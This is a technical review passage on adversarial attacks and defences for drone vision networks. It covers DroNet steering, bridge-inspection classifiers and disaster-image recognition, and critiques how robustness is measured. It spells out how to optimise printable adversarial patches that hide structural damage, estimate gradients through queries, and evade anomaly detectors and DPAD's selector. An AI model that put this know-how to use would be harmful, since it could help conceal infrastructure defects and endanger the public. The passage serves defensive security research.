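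Retraining raised the total training time from 4.12 to 16.52 hours. If that total includes making the perturbed images, there were at most about 6,000 of them, since OTA takes 7.42 seconds per image and would need the full extra 12.4 hours to make that many, leaving no time for the retraining itself. DroNet's collision data alone contain about 32,000 images. A small training set could partly explain the weak result, but Marcello notes that the paper is unclear about the training conditions.

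Deng and colleagues had found a similar pattern two years earlier in three car-steering networks. They retrained each network on perturbed images from one attack at a time. The table shows the results when the same attack produced the training and test images. IT-FGSM is a targeted form of FGSM with five small steps, and Opt is an optimisation attack similar to OTA. An attack succeeds if it changes the steering by more than 0.3.

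| Network | IT-FGSM, before | IT-FGSM, after | Opt, before | Opt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 39.3% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 31.8% | 12.0% | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG16 | 16.2% | 5.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Retraining clearly helped against IT-FGSM, whose settings limit the change to any pixel to 0.05. Opt is designed to find small perturbations but has no upper limit on their size, and retraining barely affected it on two of the three networks. The other three attacks in the study still succeeded at least 89% of the time after every kind of retraining. Adversarial training may protect a steering network only against weak attacks, or it may also force stronger attacks to use larger perturbations, which success rates don't measure when perturbation size is unlimited.

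### Why the gain may look small

Tian and colleagues made their training images once, against the original network. Marcello reports that most of OTA's successful images move the output by only slightly more than $\tau$. Retraining therefore has to change the network very little for these images to fail, and OTA can then search for new ones that are slightly farther from the original image or differ from it in another way.

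The min-max training of Mądry and colleagues avoids this problem by attacking the current network at every batch. With OTA, one pass over DroNet's 32,000 collision images would take 66 hours, and training needs many passes. FNA, the one-step attack, would take just under an hour per pass at its published speed. A short run of PGD would be the usual compromise.

The missing budget makes the success rates hard to interpret even with better training images. To be useful, the retrained network must still give a collision value near 0 on a clear path and near 1 in front of an obstacle. Whatever value it gives for an image before the attack, at least one of these two values is about 0.5 or more away. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could therefore replace the whole image with a stored picture of a clear path or an obstacle and achieve almost any target change in the output up to 0.5.

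The highest possible success rate in the first three rows of the DroNet table is thus close to 100% for any working network, however robust. A lower rate mainly reflects how often OTA's search failed. The retrained DroNet could be much more robust than the 97.61% rate suggests if OTA now needs perturbations that anyone would notice, or no more robust than before if retraining only made the search harder.

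### Measuring robustness when the output is a number

The missing measurement is $d_\tau(x)$, the size of the smallest perturbation of an image $x$ that changes the output by at least $\tau$. The curve $\rho_\tau(\epsilon)$ then shows the share of test images for which $d_\tau(x)$ is larger than $\epsilon$. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend such curves for classifiers, using the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The regression version uses an output change of at least $\tau$ instead of a label change.

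OTA computes an estimate of $d_\tau(x)$ for every image on which it succeeds. For the original DroNet at $\tau = 0.25$, the average relative input change was 0.109, or about 14 grey levels per pixel. Marcello's tables don't include this figure for the defended networks. A success rate of 97.61% is compatible with an average change of 0.12 for the retrained network, which would mean that the extra 12 hours of training achieved almost nothing. It is also compatible with an average of 0.40, which would mean changing a typical pixel by about 50 grey levels, enough for anyone watching the video to see.

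The whole curve is more informative than one point on it, because two networks' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked existing image classifiers at different budgets and found that the order changed heavily with the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when the $L_2$ budget changed.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful perturbation, so high measured robustness may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This check is especially important for DroNet because OTA's perturbations are suspiciously large even on the undefended network.

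One can also fix the perturbation budget and measure the error. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) defines a regression model as $(\epsilon, \delta)$-robust at an input if no change smaller than $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than $\delta$. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) uses a simpler test and reports the root-mean-square error on inputs perturbed with FGSM and PGD at fixed budgets. This measure is useful for a steering network because it converts directly into degrees, and from there into metres of drift. It should be repeated at several budgets, because a single budget does not show how the error changes with perturbation size.

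Either measure needs to be reported alongside the error on clean images, because a network that always outputs "straight ahead" withstands every attack but is useless. Deng and colleagues reported that their networks' root-mean-square errors on clean images were 0.091 to 0.106 before retraining and 0.079 to 0.116 afterwards, so retraining caused little loss of accuracy. Marcello's tables for the defended DroNet contain success rates and training times but no steering error.

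For some regression models, the controller needs to be tested too, because an average prediction error would not show whether the aircraft remains stable. *A Novel Flight Dynamics Modeling Using Robust Support Vector Regression* describes a model that predicts how the motion of a drone, the UAS-S4, responds to its controls. The researchers checked its predictions at 216 flight conditions, partly by comparing eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether a disturbance dies away or grows. They also put the model into a simulated control loop, where it gave the shortest rise and settling times but failed under adversarial attack, so they retrained it on attacked data.

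### Guarantees instead of attacks

Randomized smoothing avoids the dependence on a particular attack. The smoothed model $g$ adds random noise to the input many times and averages the original model's outputs:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. As *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) explains, this gives the model some provable robustness without retraining. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one and the average prediction can't change much.

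For large images, the simplest guarantee of this kind is very weak. If an output always lies between −1 and 1, a perturbation with $L_2$ norm $r$ can move its average by at most $2\,(2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With strong noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, about 25 grey levels, and an allowed steering change of 0.25, the guarantee covers perturbations with a norm up to about 0.03. FNA's published example settings give a norm of 0.5, sixteen times as large. Averaging over 100 noisy copies at 20 frames a second would also take 2,000 network runs a second, far more than a small drone's computer can handle.

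This bound uses only the range of the output. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) obtain tighter guarantees by also using the mean, variance and gradient of the smoothed model. They demonstrate these guarantees on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits and describe smoothing for regression as under-explored.

### Distillation without classes

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced defensive distillation for classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number $T$ greater than 1, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image,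 for example 80% for the digit 7 and 20% for the digit 1. A second network learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and the defender then runs it at $T = 1$. On one of the networks tested, this reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

A steering network has no class probabilities to imitate. Deng and colleagues therefore had the second network imitate both the output and the activations of an internal layer. They had noticed that images with similar steering outputs can produce uncorrelated activations there, which gives the second network more to learn from than the output alone. Tian and colleagues used the same loss for DroNet:

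$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda\,\|z_i - z'_i\| + \|F(x_i) - F'(x_i)\|\right)$$

$F$ is the original network and $F'$ the new one, which has the same architecture. The vectors $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the activations of their last dense layers for image $x_i$. Both Deng and colleagues and Marcello call $\lambda$ a temperature, but it is only a weight that sets how much the internal activations count. Tian and colleagues report five settings, all at $\tau = 0.25$:

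| $\lambda$ | OTA success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.93% |
| 0.05 | 96.71% |
| 0.1 | 61.24% |
| 0.5 | 73.50% |
| 1.0 | 82.88% |

The rate at $\lambda = 0$ is exactly that of the undefended network. Deng and colleagues use $\lambda = 0$ to denote the original network, and Tian and colleagues probably did too. Distillation took 8.46 hours, about as long as training DroNet twice. At its best setting, it took less time than adversarial training and was apparently much more effective. Deng and colleagues also highlight $\lambda = 0.1$, which cut IT-FGSM's success rate on the Epoch network from about 60% to nearly 10%. Distillation weakened Opt too, but gave no useful protection against universal perturbations or AdvGAN, an attack that trains a separate network to produce perturbations.

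It is unclear why this loss should make a network robust. An exact copy of the original network would bring the loss to zero but have all the original's weaknesses. In the classification method, the gradients shrink because the defender lowers the temperature after training, and the regression version has no such step. Any protection must therefore come from differences between the second network and the first. The sudden drop between 0.05 and 0.1 may then be partly due to chance in a particular training run. Repeating each setting from several random starting weights would show how much.

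Even if the 61.24% figure is accurate, a drone remains exposed. If OTA causes a 22.5-degree steering error on 61% of frames, always to the same side, and has no effect on the rest, the yaw command is off by about 14 degrees on average.

### Testing a distilled network with adaptive attacks

Distillation's record in classification is a reason to doubt the 61.24%. Less than a year after the method appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reimplemented it for handwritten digits at $T = 100$, the setting that was hardest to attack. The original attack succeeded on only 0.45% of images, which they traced to the size of the scores.

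A network trained at $T = 100$ learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, so they still give confident probabilities after division by $T$. In one experiment, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. The attack chose pixels by their effect on these scores and treated all score changes as equally important. But when a class already has a score of −100, a rise to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero. The attack therefore rejected useful pixels because they also caused score changes that did not matter, and larger scores made this mistake far more common.

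Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again before taking the gradients of the probabilities, because these gradients otherwise vanish. Papernot and colleagues had measured a reduction by a factor of $10^{30}$. Carlini and Wagner also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack's success rate against the distilled network rose to 96.4%, with an average of 4.7% of the pixels changed. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had provided no security.

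An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by computing the perturbation on another network trained for the same task. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the method's inventors, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version.

DroNet has no softmax, so Carlini and Wagner's correction does not apply directly, but their question of why the attack fails is still relevant. OTA does not limit the size of the perturbation, and a perturbation that moves the output by 0.25 exists for practically every image. OTA still fails on 39% of images, probably because its search gets stuck. Marcello describes each step as the gradient multiplied by 0.0001, so a network with smaller gradients would slow the search even if a damaging image were close by.

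Several tests would show whether the attack's search got stuck or the network is actually robust. One is PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, so gradients that are merely small do not slow it down. More steps and more random starting points would show whether OTA stopped too early. A tester could also feed the distilled network the images that fool the original one. An attacker would probably try this too, since DroNet's original weights are public and the distilled network closely imitates the original. If all these attacks still needed clearly larger perturbations than they did before distillation, the gain would be credible.

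### DPAD: choosing a defence by the strength of the attack

Adversarial training usually involves a compromise, because a network trained to withstand strong perturbations may be less accurate on clean data. In *DPAD*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid a single compromise by keeping several models and choosing among them for each input. Their defence protects models that predict a drone's trajectory and state from time series of flight measurements. If a fault detector relies on these predictions, a wrong one can hide a fault or raise a false alarm.

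DPAD first estimates how strongly an attacker has perturbed the input. To help with this, it adds features from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data. For example, a drone might either hover at about 0 metres per second or cruise at about 10, with a spread of 1 in both cases. A reading of 5 then looks suspicious because it is five spreads from both centres, even though it lies between them. A predictor that receives only the raw reading has to learn this, while the mixture model can supply it directly, for instance as the probability that the reading belongs to each cluster.

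With these features, the $R^2$ of the strength prediction rose from 0.685 to 0.943. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that a prediction explains, so the unexplained share fell from 31.5% to 5.7%. If the true strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the typical error falls from about 0.016 to 0.007, so DPAD is much less likely to pick a model meant for a weaker or stronger attack.

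DPAD then passes the input to a suitable defended sub-model, or to the original model if that is the better choice, so clean data can keep the accuracy of the undefended model. On the UAV_Delivery data set, Xu and colleagues report about 80% lower prediction errors under what they call hybrid attacks, while accuracy on clean samples stayed high. Each prediction took 2.744 milliseconds, or about 364 predictions a second.

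The university's page for the paper gives the reduction as "up to 80%", which would make 80% the best case, not the typical one. The remaining error also depends on how large the error was under attack. If an attack raises a position error from 1 metre to 10, an 80% reduction leaves an error of 2 metres, twice the normal error.

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues don't name the attacks or the rival defences, say what the attacker knew, or mention any attack aimed at the selector. The 80% is therefore evidence of protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the selector. An attacker who knows about it could look for a perturbation that misleads the original model while keeping the estimated strength close to zero. DPAD would then pass the input to the original, undefended model. In the hovering and cruising example, a speed changed from 10 to 10.5 stays well inside the cruising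 cluster, but a series of such small changes might add up to a wrong trajectory.

An attack that follows gradients through the whole system could miss this weakness, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change which model the selector chooses. The gradient therefore contains no information about how to change that choice. A fair test would attack each model separately and require the selector to choose that model for the altered input.

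Deng and colleagues faced a similar problem with feature squeezing, which compares a steering network's output on the camera image with its output on a simplified copy and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. At the best threshold, it detected 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of normal images, or one false alarm a second at 20 frames a second. They didn't test a known attack designed to evade it, because that attack took 20 to 30 seconds per image even on small pictures of digits and so seemed too slow to use against a moving car. That reasoning doesn't apply to universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare before the flight.

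## Bridge inspection when risky areas are classified as safe

A wrong output from an inspection network may remove a damaged part of a bridge from the list of places that need repair, though it doesn't change the drone's flight as a wrong output from DroNet does. Raja, Njilla and Yuan (2022) studied attacks with this effect in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Toward AI-Assisted UAV Infrastructure Inspection*, which followed a conference paper, *Blur the Eyes of UAV* (2021). Raja's doctoral dissertation, *Secure integration of AI and UAVs for robust UAV operations* (2023), also includes the case, alongside attacks on software that looks for anomalies in a drone's data.

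### From the flight to the repair decision

*TEE-Protected Drone Inspection for Critical Infrastructure* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical inspection, in which a pilot plans and supervises the flight. The drone takes photographs, and sometimes thermal images or LiDAR scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses), and records the time and position of each. The data travel to a ground station by radio or on a memory card, then to the operator's offices, where staff check and analyse them and update the structure's records. Some drones also run a neural network on board and send data to the ground only when the data need further processing, for instance after the network detects a defect on a cable.

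Raja and colleagues attacked a network that runs on board the drone. Hanfeld and colleagues describe it as an image classifier that identifies risk-prone regions in photographs of a bridge. The attacker wants the network to classify such a region as safe. Raja and colleagues developed white-box and black-box versions of the attack.

### A patch that someone could print and put up

Both versions use adversarial patches. The attack searches the whole image for the best positions, but a patch may lie only on a physical object, and its colours must be ones that a printer can produce. Written as an optimisation, these limits look like this:

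$$\min_{p,\,M}\; f\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot p\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \subseteq O,\;\; p_i \in C$$

$f$ is the network's score for "risk-prone", $x$ is the photograph and $p$ is the pattern. The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the expression in brackets is the photograph with the patch pasted in. $O$ is the set of pixels that show physical objects, and $C$ is the set of printable colours.

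With the weights in hand, an attacker can solve this by a procedure much like PGD:

1. Separate the pixels that show the structure from those that show sky, water or empty space.
2. Choose a position on the structure and a starting pattern.
3. Compute the gradient of the risk score with respect to the pattern's pixels, and change the pattern so that the score falls.
4. Replace each colour with the nearest printable one. This is the projection step of PGD with a different allowed set.
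5. Repeat until the score stops falling, then try other positions and keep the best result.

Searching for the patch's position takes most of the computation. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, a patch of 20 by 20 has 32,761 possible positions. Trying only positions 20 pixels apart reduces this to 100. Requiring the patch to lie on a physical object also saves some computation, because the attacker can skip every position in the sky.

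An attacker without the network's weights can estimate the gradient from queries. The attacker raises one pixel of the patch slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores to find that pixel's effect. A greyscale patch of 400 pixels needs 800 queries per step, and a colour patch of the same size needs 2,400. The attacker needs a copy of the inspection software that reports its scores, since nobody can run thousands of queries on someone else's drone in flight. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the patch on a similar network trained on photographs of bridges. Attacks transferred this way rarely worked on Deng and colleagues' steering networks, but they may work better here because the bridge network is a classifier.

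### What the limits cost the attacker

Limiting a perturbation to a patch reduces the area the attacker can use but allows much larger changes within it. In the linear example used to explain FGSM, with a mean absolute gradient of 0.001, changing all 40,000 pixels by 0.005 shifted the output by 0.2. On mid-grey concrete, a printed pattern can change a pixel by up to 0.5 before it reaches black or white, so a much smaller number of pixels has the same effect:

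$$0.5 \times 0.001 \times 400 = 0.2$$

The patch is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, or 1% of the image. Outdoors, a camera never records ink on a surface as perfectly black or white. If the usable range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, each pixel can change by only 0.4, and the patch has to grow from 400 to 500 pixels.

The rule about physical objects can only weaken the attack, because the best position on an object is never better than the best position anywhere. The effect is probably small for this task because damage is always on the structure, so the attacker can still use the pixels around it, which presumably matter most to the network.

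The farther the drone flies from the bridge, the larger the printed patch has to be. A patch that fills a tenth of the photograph's width must be 40 centimetres wide if the photograph covers 4 metres of concrete, and 2 metres wide if it covers 20 metres. An attacker would have to fix a patch of that size to a pier or the underside of a deck without attracting attention.

Viewpoint, which neither limit covers, is a larger obstacle for the attacker. A sheet on a pier stays in place while the drone photographs it from several positions. Hanfeld and colleagues note that, unlike an attack on a drone's estimate of its own motion, the bridge attack did not account for sequences of images and different viewing angles. If the same crack appeared in five overlapping photographs, a patch that works on 80% of photographs would make the network miss the crack in all five only about a third of the time,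 assuming the successes were independent ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Overlapping photographs resemble each other, so the true figure would lie between a third and 80%.

A pattern fixed to one object can work from many viewpoints. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from a wide range of distances and angles. The researchers designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which would not seem out of place on a bridge either. Unlike stop signs, stained concrete looks different from pier to pier, so an attacker would need photographs of the particular bridge.

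An attacker who can get close enough to put up a patch could often paint over the crack instead. Paint hides the damage from people as well as from the network, and it requires no knowledge of the model. A patch is better mainly when the attacker can't reach the damage or the damage is too large to cover, because a patch can be smaller than the damage and some distance from it, as long as both are in the region the network classifies.

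### Fifty damaged images in a thousand

After a successful attack on an inspection, the drone has still followed its route, kept its distance from the structure and landed with a full set of photographs, so the failure is less obvious than a crash. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a benchmark for drones controlled by large language models, includes attacks that make a drone mislabel power lines or wind turbines. The paper warns that attacks on perception may impair the mission without directly violating any safety constraint. A monitor that checks only for unsafe flying would raise no alarm in such cases.

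The usual measure of missed damage is recall, the share of damaged images that the network marks as damaged. Suppose an inspection produces 1,000 images, 50 of which show damage. The table compares a recall of 96% in normal operation with 60% under attack. Both recall values and the 4% false-alarm rate are invented for illustration.

| | Recall 96% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged images marked | 48 | 30 |
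| Damaged images missed | 2 | 20 |
| Sound images marked by mistake | 38 | 38 |
| Total marked for a person to check | 86 | 68 |
| Total labelled safe | 914 | 932 |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 96.0% | 94.2% |

The attack causes ten times as many misses but lowers the overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure here because damage is so rare that a program that labelled every image safe would be right 95% of the time. The number of marked images also falls from 86 to 68, so the bridge appears to be in better condition to the staff who receive the results.

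The harm from the 18 extra misses depends on which defects are missed and how fast they grow before the next inspection. An attacker might need to hide only one defect. Ordinary misses are usually corrected at the next inspection. At a recall of 96%, the chance of missing the same defect twice in a row is 0.16% if the errors are independent. But a patch that stays on the bridge can cause the same error at every inspection while the operator keeps using the same network.

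Raja and colleagues evaluated adversarial training as a defence, in which the model learns from patched photographs with their correct labels. This reduced the misclassification of risky areas. They call the attacks effective and the defence an improvement but give no miss rates for either, so the following figures are again invented.

Suppose retraining raises recall under attack from 60% to 84% but lowers recall on unaltered images from 96% to 92%. On an attacked bridge, the network misses 8 damaged images instead of 20, a gain of 12. On every other bridge it misses 4 instead of 2. If attackers reach a share $a$ of all bridges, retraining reduces the total number of misses only if

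$$12a > 2(1-a)$$

or when attackers reach more than one bridge in seven. If attacks are rarer than that, the retrained network misses more damage overall. Counting images undervalues the defence if attackers pick the most dangerous defects, but even a small loss on unaltered images is expensive, because it affects every inspection.

The loss may be smaller than this in practice, since Deng and colleagues found that retraining steering networks only slightly reduced their accuracy on clean images. An operator can also lower the score at which the software marks a region, so that fewer of the errors are misses and more are false alarms. If recall on clean images stays at 96% and the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 10%, staff have 57 more photographs to check per bridge. At a minute each, this adds about an hour, which is little extra time for an inspection of a whole bridge.

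The training images also have to match the structures the drone will inspect. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), a paper on onboard drone inspection software, notes that cracks and corrosion often look different on concrete, steel and composite materials. Training a network to resist patches on concrete may not protect it against patches on a steel girder.

### What reviewers see, and what they don't

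Operators use drones partly to save labour. *UAV-Based Infrastructure Inspections* (2026), a literature review, describes traditional inspection by teams of experts as slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, and reports that a drone can finish in a fraction of the time. Software that finds defects in the images saves more time, but an inspection relies more on that software to find damage when people look at fewer of the images themselves.

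In *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion*, Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen (2025) use software that suggests possible damage on a bridge, which a person then assesses. This review is well suited to removing false alarms, but it catches missed damage only if the person also looks at photographs that the software left unmarked, or notices the damage in another photograph of the same spot. In the example, a reviewer who checks only the marked photographs sees none of the 20 that the attack has hidden.

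Mislabeling a risky area as safe is worse if the drone filters images during the flight. If the drone sends data down only when its onboard network finds something, the mislabeled photograph may never reach the ground. Inspectors then can't review it to catch the error, unless the drone stores every photograph onboard.

Spot checks can reveal widespread misses with little effort. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen images from those labelled safe and recognises any damage in them. At a recall of 60%, 20 of the 932 "safe" images show damage, and the reviewer has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. At the normal recall of 96%, the chance is only about 21%, so finding damage is a reason to check the rest. Spot checks work less well against an attacker who hides a single defect. The reviewer has an 11% chance of seeing the defect if it appears in one photograph and a 43% chance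 if it appears in five.

Checking the images about which the network is least certain can fail against a deliberate attack, even though it sounds more efficient than checking at random. An attacker who minimises the risk score has no reason to stop just below the threshold. The most successful patches give scores close to zero, which the software reports as a confident "safe", so those images are checked last.

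Automated severity scoring has the same weakness if it runs after detection, because the software grades only the regions that the network has marked. A missed crack gets no grade, and a maintenance database may then treat it as sound concrete. If a network estimates severity directly from the image, an attacker can also lower the grade. On a five-point scale, a change from 4 to 2 would leave the crack in the report but move it far down the list of repairs. A reviewer could correct the grade after opening the photograph, but might not reach it in time if they start with the highest scores.

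Newer inspection software uses vision-language models, which describe an image in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of defects. According to *From Pixels to Semantics*, these models can produce invented or inconsistent descriptions that are hard to check automatically, and practical use requires findings that people can verify. Such a model could provide a second check on images that the onboard classifier labels safe, because a patch computed for a small classifier may not affect a much larger and different model. It is less useful on its own, because an engineer who reads a fluent description of sound concrete has little reason to open the photograph.

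### Signed data and an altered scene

Wang's paper deals with attackers who tamper with inspection data after the camera has recorded the scene. They include outsiders on the radio link, but also insiders, such as a pilot who deletes photographs of a defect or changes their recorded location. Wang's design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that can keep a region of a computer's memory closed to all other software, including the operating system. The protected region is known as an enclave. The design works as follows:

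1. Before the flight, a server at the operator's offices checks a hash of the program in the drone's enclave. A hash is a short code computed from the program, and any alteration of the program changes it.
2. If the hash is correct, the server and the enclave agree on a key for encrypting the mission's data. The enclave also creates a pair of signing keys, sends the public key to the server and keeps the private key to itself.
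3. During the flight, the sensor data go into the enclave, which processes them and checks them for anomalies.
4. The enclave encrypts the results, including any anomaly warnings, and signs them with its private key.
5. The operator's server checks the signature with the public key and decrypts the results.

Nobody outside the enclave has the private key, so the server can detect any result that a pilot has edited or an outsider has replaced. An attack on the radio link like the one that Tian and colleagues assumed against DroNet would fail for the same reason. Wang supports these conclusions by reasoning through attack scenarios, not with experiments. However, a signature on each file doesn't show whether a file is missing, so the enclave would also have to sign the number of photographs taken to expose a pilot who deletes a few.

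None of these steps protects against an adversarial patch on the bridge. The camera records the patch accurately, and the hash is correct because nobody has changed the program. The network then labels the damaged region safe, and the enclave signs that label. The operator can be sure that the approved program produced the result from the data it received and that nobody has altered the result since, but the signature cannot show that the result is correct.

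The anomaly detector is the one part of the design that could react to a patch. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. Its average error over the $n$ pixels of an image is

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\|x - D(E(x))\|_2^2$$

The autoencoder learns from data recorded on normal flights, so it usually rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Wang expects any tampering with the images to raise the reconstruction error enough for the detector to flag it. This is doubtful for a small patch. If the squared error is normally 0.01 per pixel and a patch covering 1% of the image has a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, the average rises only to 0.0124, which may be within the ordinary variation between photographs. A detector that used the highest error in any small area would catch the patch much more easily, but it would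 also flag stains, real graffiti and new cracks.

An attacker who knows the detector can also design the patch to lower the risk score while keeping the reconstruction error low. This threat should be taken seriously because Raja's dissertation, which also covers attacks on the inspection network, found that adversarial inputs could significantly mislead state-of-the-art anomaly detectors for drones. Running a detector inside an enclave protects its code and weights from tampering but doesn't change how it responds to a misleading image.

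Other defences work on the image. *D2.2 Report on adversarial context aware and anomaly detection techniques* (2026), from GuardAI, a research project on protecting AI perception systems, covers two that are relevant to patches. Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the network, and patch recovery tries to restore correct detections in an image that contains a patch. In an inspection, both could erase evidence of damage. A hairline crack is a small, high-contrast detail, much like those purification removes, and software that fills in a suspicious area with plausible concrete might cover the damage too. It would be safer to mark the area and send the original photograph to a person.

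A thermal image or LiDAR scan of the same spot can also expose a patch, because a pattern designed for a colour camera may have little effect on either. Comparing new photographs with those from the last inspection would reveal a pattern added since then, whatever label the network gives the region. If the enclave in Wang's design signed the original photographs as well as the results, the operator could trust that nobody had altered the older set.

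## Adversarial training for aerial disaster recognition

After a flood or earthquake, drones can take more photographs than rescue teams have time to look through, so a neural network may sort the images first. In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, Kose and Zhou (2025) attacked such a network and then retrained it to resist the attack. As in bridge inspection, a wrong label doesn't affect the drone's flight. But people trapped by a flood may have only hours, so there is less time to correct a mistake than after a missed crack, when the bridge can usually be inspected again.

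Retraining raised the network's accuracy under attack from less than a third to at least three quarters, a far larger gain than DroNet showed. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), a review of networks that label aerial and satellite images, describes reliable performance under attack as an open challenge. The way the researchers measured such a large gain therefore needs close examination.

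### One classifier and 45 attack settings

The network is a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. Kose and Zhou started from weights trained on everyday photographs and trained the network further on AIDERV2, a collection of disaster images taken from drones and satellites. They used 4,000 images, 1,000 for each of four classes (earthquake, fire, flood and normal). They used 3,200 of these for training, 400 for checking progress during training and 400 for the final test.

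They attacked the network with PGD, using budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, step sizes of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.010 and 0.020, and 10, 20 or 30 steps. That makes 45 combinations. For adversarial training they used the same settings and a fixed mix of half clean and half perturbed images, which amounts to this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

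The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, and the second makes it resist the attack. PGD steps slow down only the training, which can take place on the ground. The retrained network has the same layers as before and labels an image just as quickly, so Kose and Zhou are mistaken when they warn that the number of steps affects how fast the network runs on a drone.

| Result on the 400 test images | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
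|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.25% | 91% |
| Accuracy under attack, highest of the 45 settings | 31.25% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, lowest of the 45 settings | 21% | 75% |

The drop in accuracy on clean images amounts to nine photographs, so chance could explain much of it. A score of 75% on 400 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with a gain of more than 50 points.

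The paper defines attack success in two ways. Its formula gives the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies, while its chart shows the drop in accuracy from clean images to attacked ones. For the retrained network, the weakest attack has a success rate of 12.8% by the formula but 3.8% by the chart. The formula also counts images that the network misclassifies without any attack, so it overstates how effective a weak attack is.

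### Scores that should be identical

Ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel by at most 0.01. The smallest budget, 4/255, is about 0.0157, so the attack never reaches it, and raising the budget has no effect. With 20 or 30 steps, the attack can reach the smallest budget but not 8/255, which is about 0.0314. The table shows accuracy under attack for this step size.

| Steps of 0.001 | Largest possible change | Undefended, at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 | Adversarially trained, at the same budgets |
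|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 31.00%, 31.00%, 31.00% | 87.2%, 86.5%, 85.1% |
| 20 | 0.020 | 29.50%, 29.25%, 29.25% | 86.0%, 85.3%, 83.4% |
| 30 | 0.030 | 28.75%, 27.50%, 27.50% | 85.0%, 84.1%, 81.5% |

Where the budget can't affect the attack, the undefended scores are identical, but the retrained scores differ by up to 2.6 points. A single network facing the same attack three times would get the same score each time, so the retrained scores probably come from different networks. Kose and Zhou write that they trained a separate model for each combination of settings. They give the total as 30, although their settings make 45 combinations.

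Some of the retrained scores also can't come from a single test on 400 images. Five of the 45 scores don't correspond to a whole number of images, even allowing for rounding. For example, 85.1% of 400 is 340.4 images. Averaging over several models would explain this, and would also explain why the retrained network's precision and recall imply 398 labelled images instead of 400.

The retrained scores always fall as the budget rises, and neither separate models nor averaging explains this. Chance differences between models would sometimes make the score rise instead, and averaging would shrink those differences. Starting the attack from a random point within the budget could produce this pattern, because a larger budget would then allow a larger change however short the steps were. But the undefended scores rule out a random start for the first round of attacks, and the paper describes the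 attacks in both rounds as identical. The differences between the retrained scores are much too small to account for the whole gain, but they leave it unclear which network produced each score.

### When a disaster gets the label "normal"

The most dangerous error is to label a disaster as normal, because rescuers may then never look at the image. If the network labels a fire as a flood, the site still gets attention, though perhaps from a team with the wrong equipment. False alarms waste rescuers' time, which becomes a serious problem when there are many.

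The precision and recall figures for clean images let us separate these errors. The undefended network labelled about 83 images as normal, and 98% of those labels were correct, so it missed about two disasters. By the same calculation, the retrained network missed about nine.

| Error on 400 clean images | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster labelled normal | 2 | about 9 |
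| Normal scene labelled as a disaster | 19 | 13 |
| One disaster labelled as another | 6 | about 14 |
| All errors | 27 | 36 |

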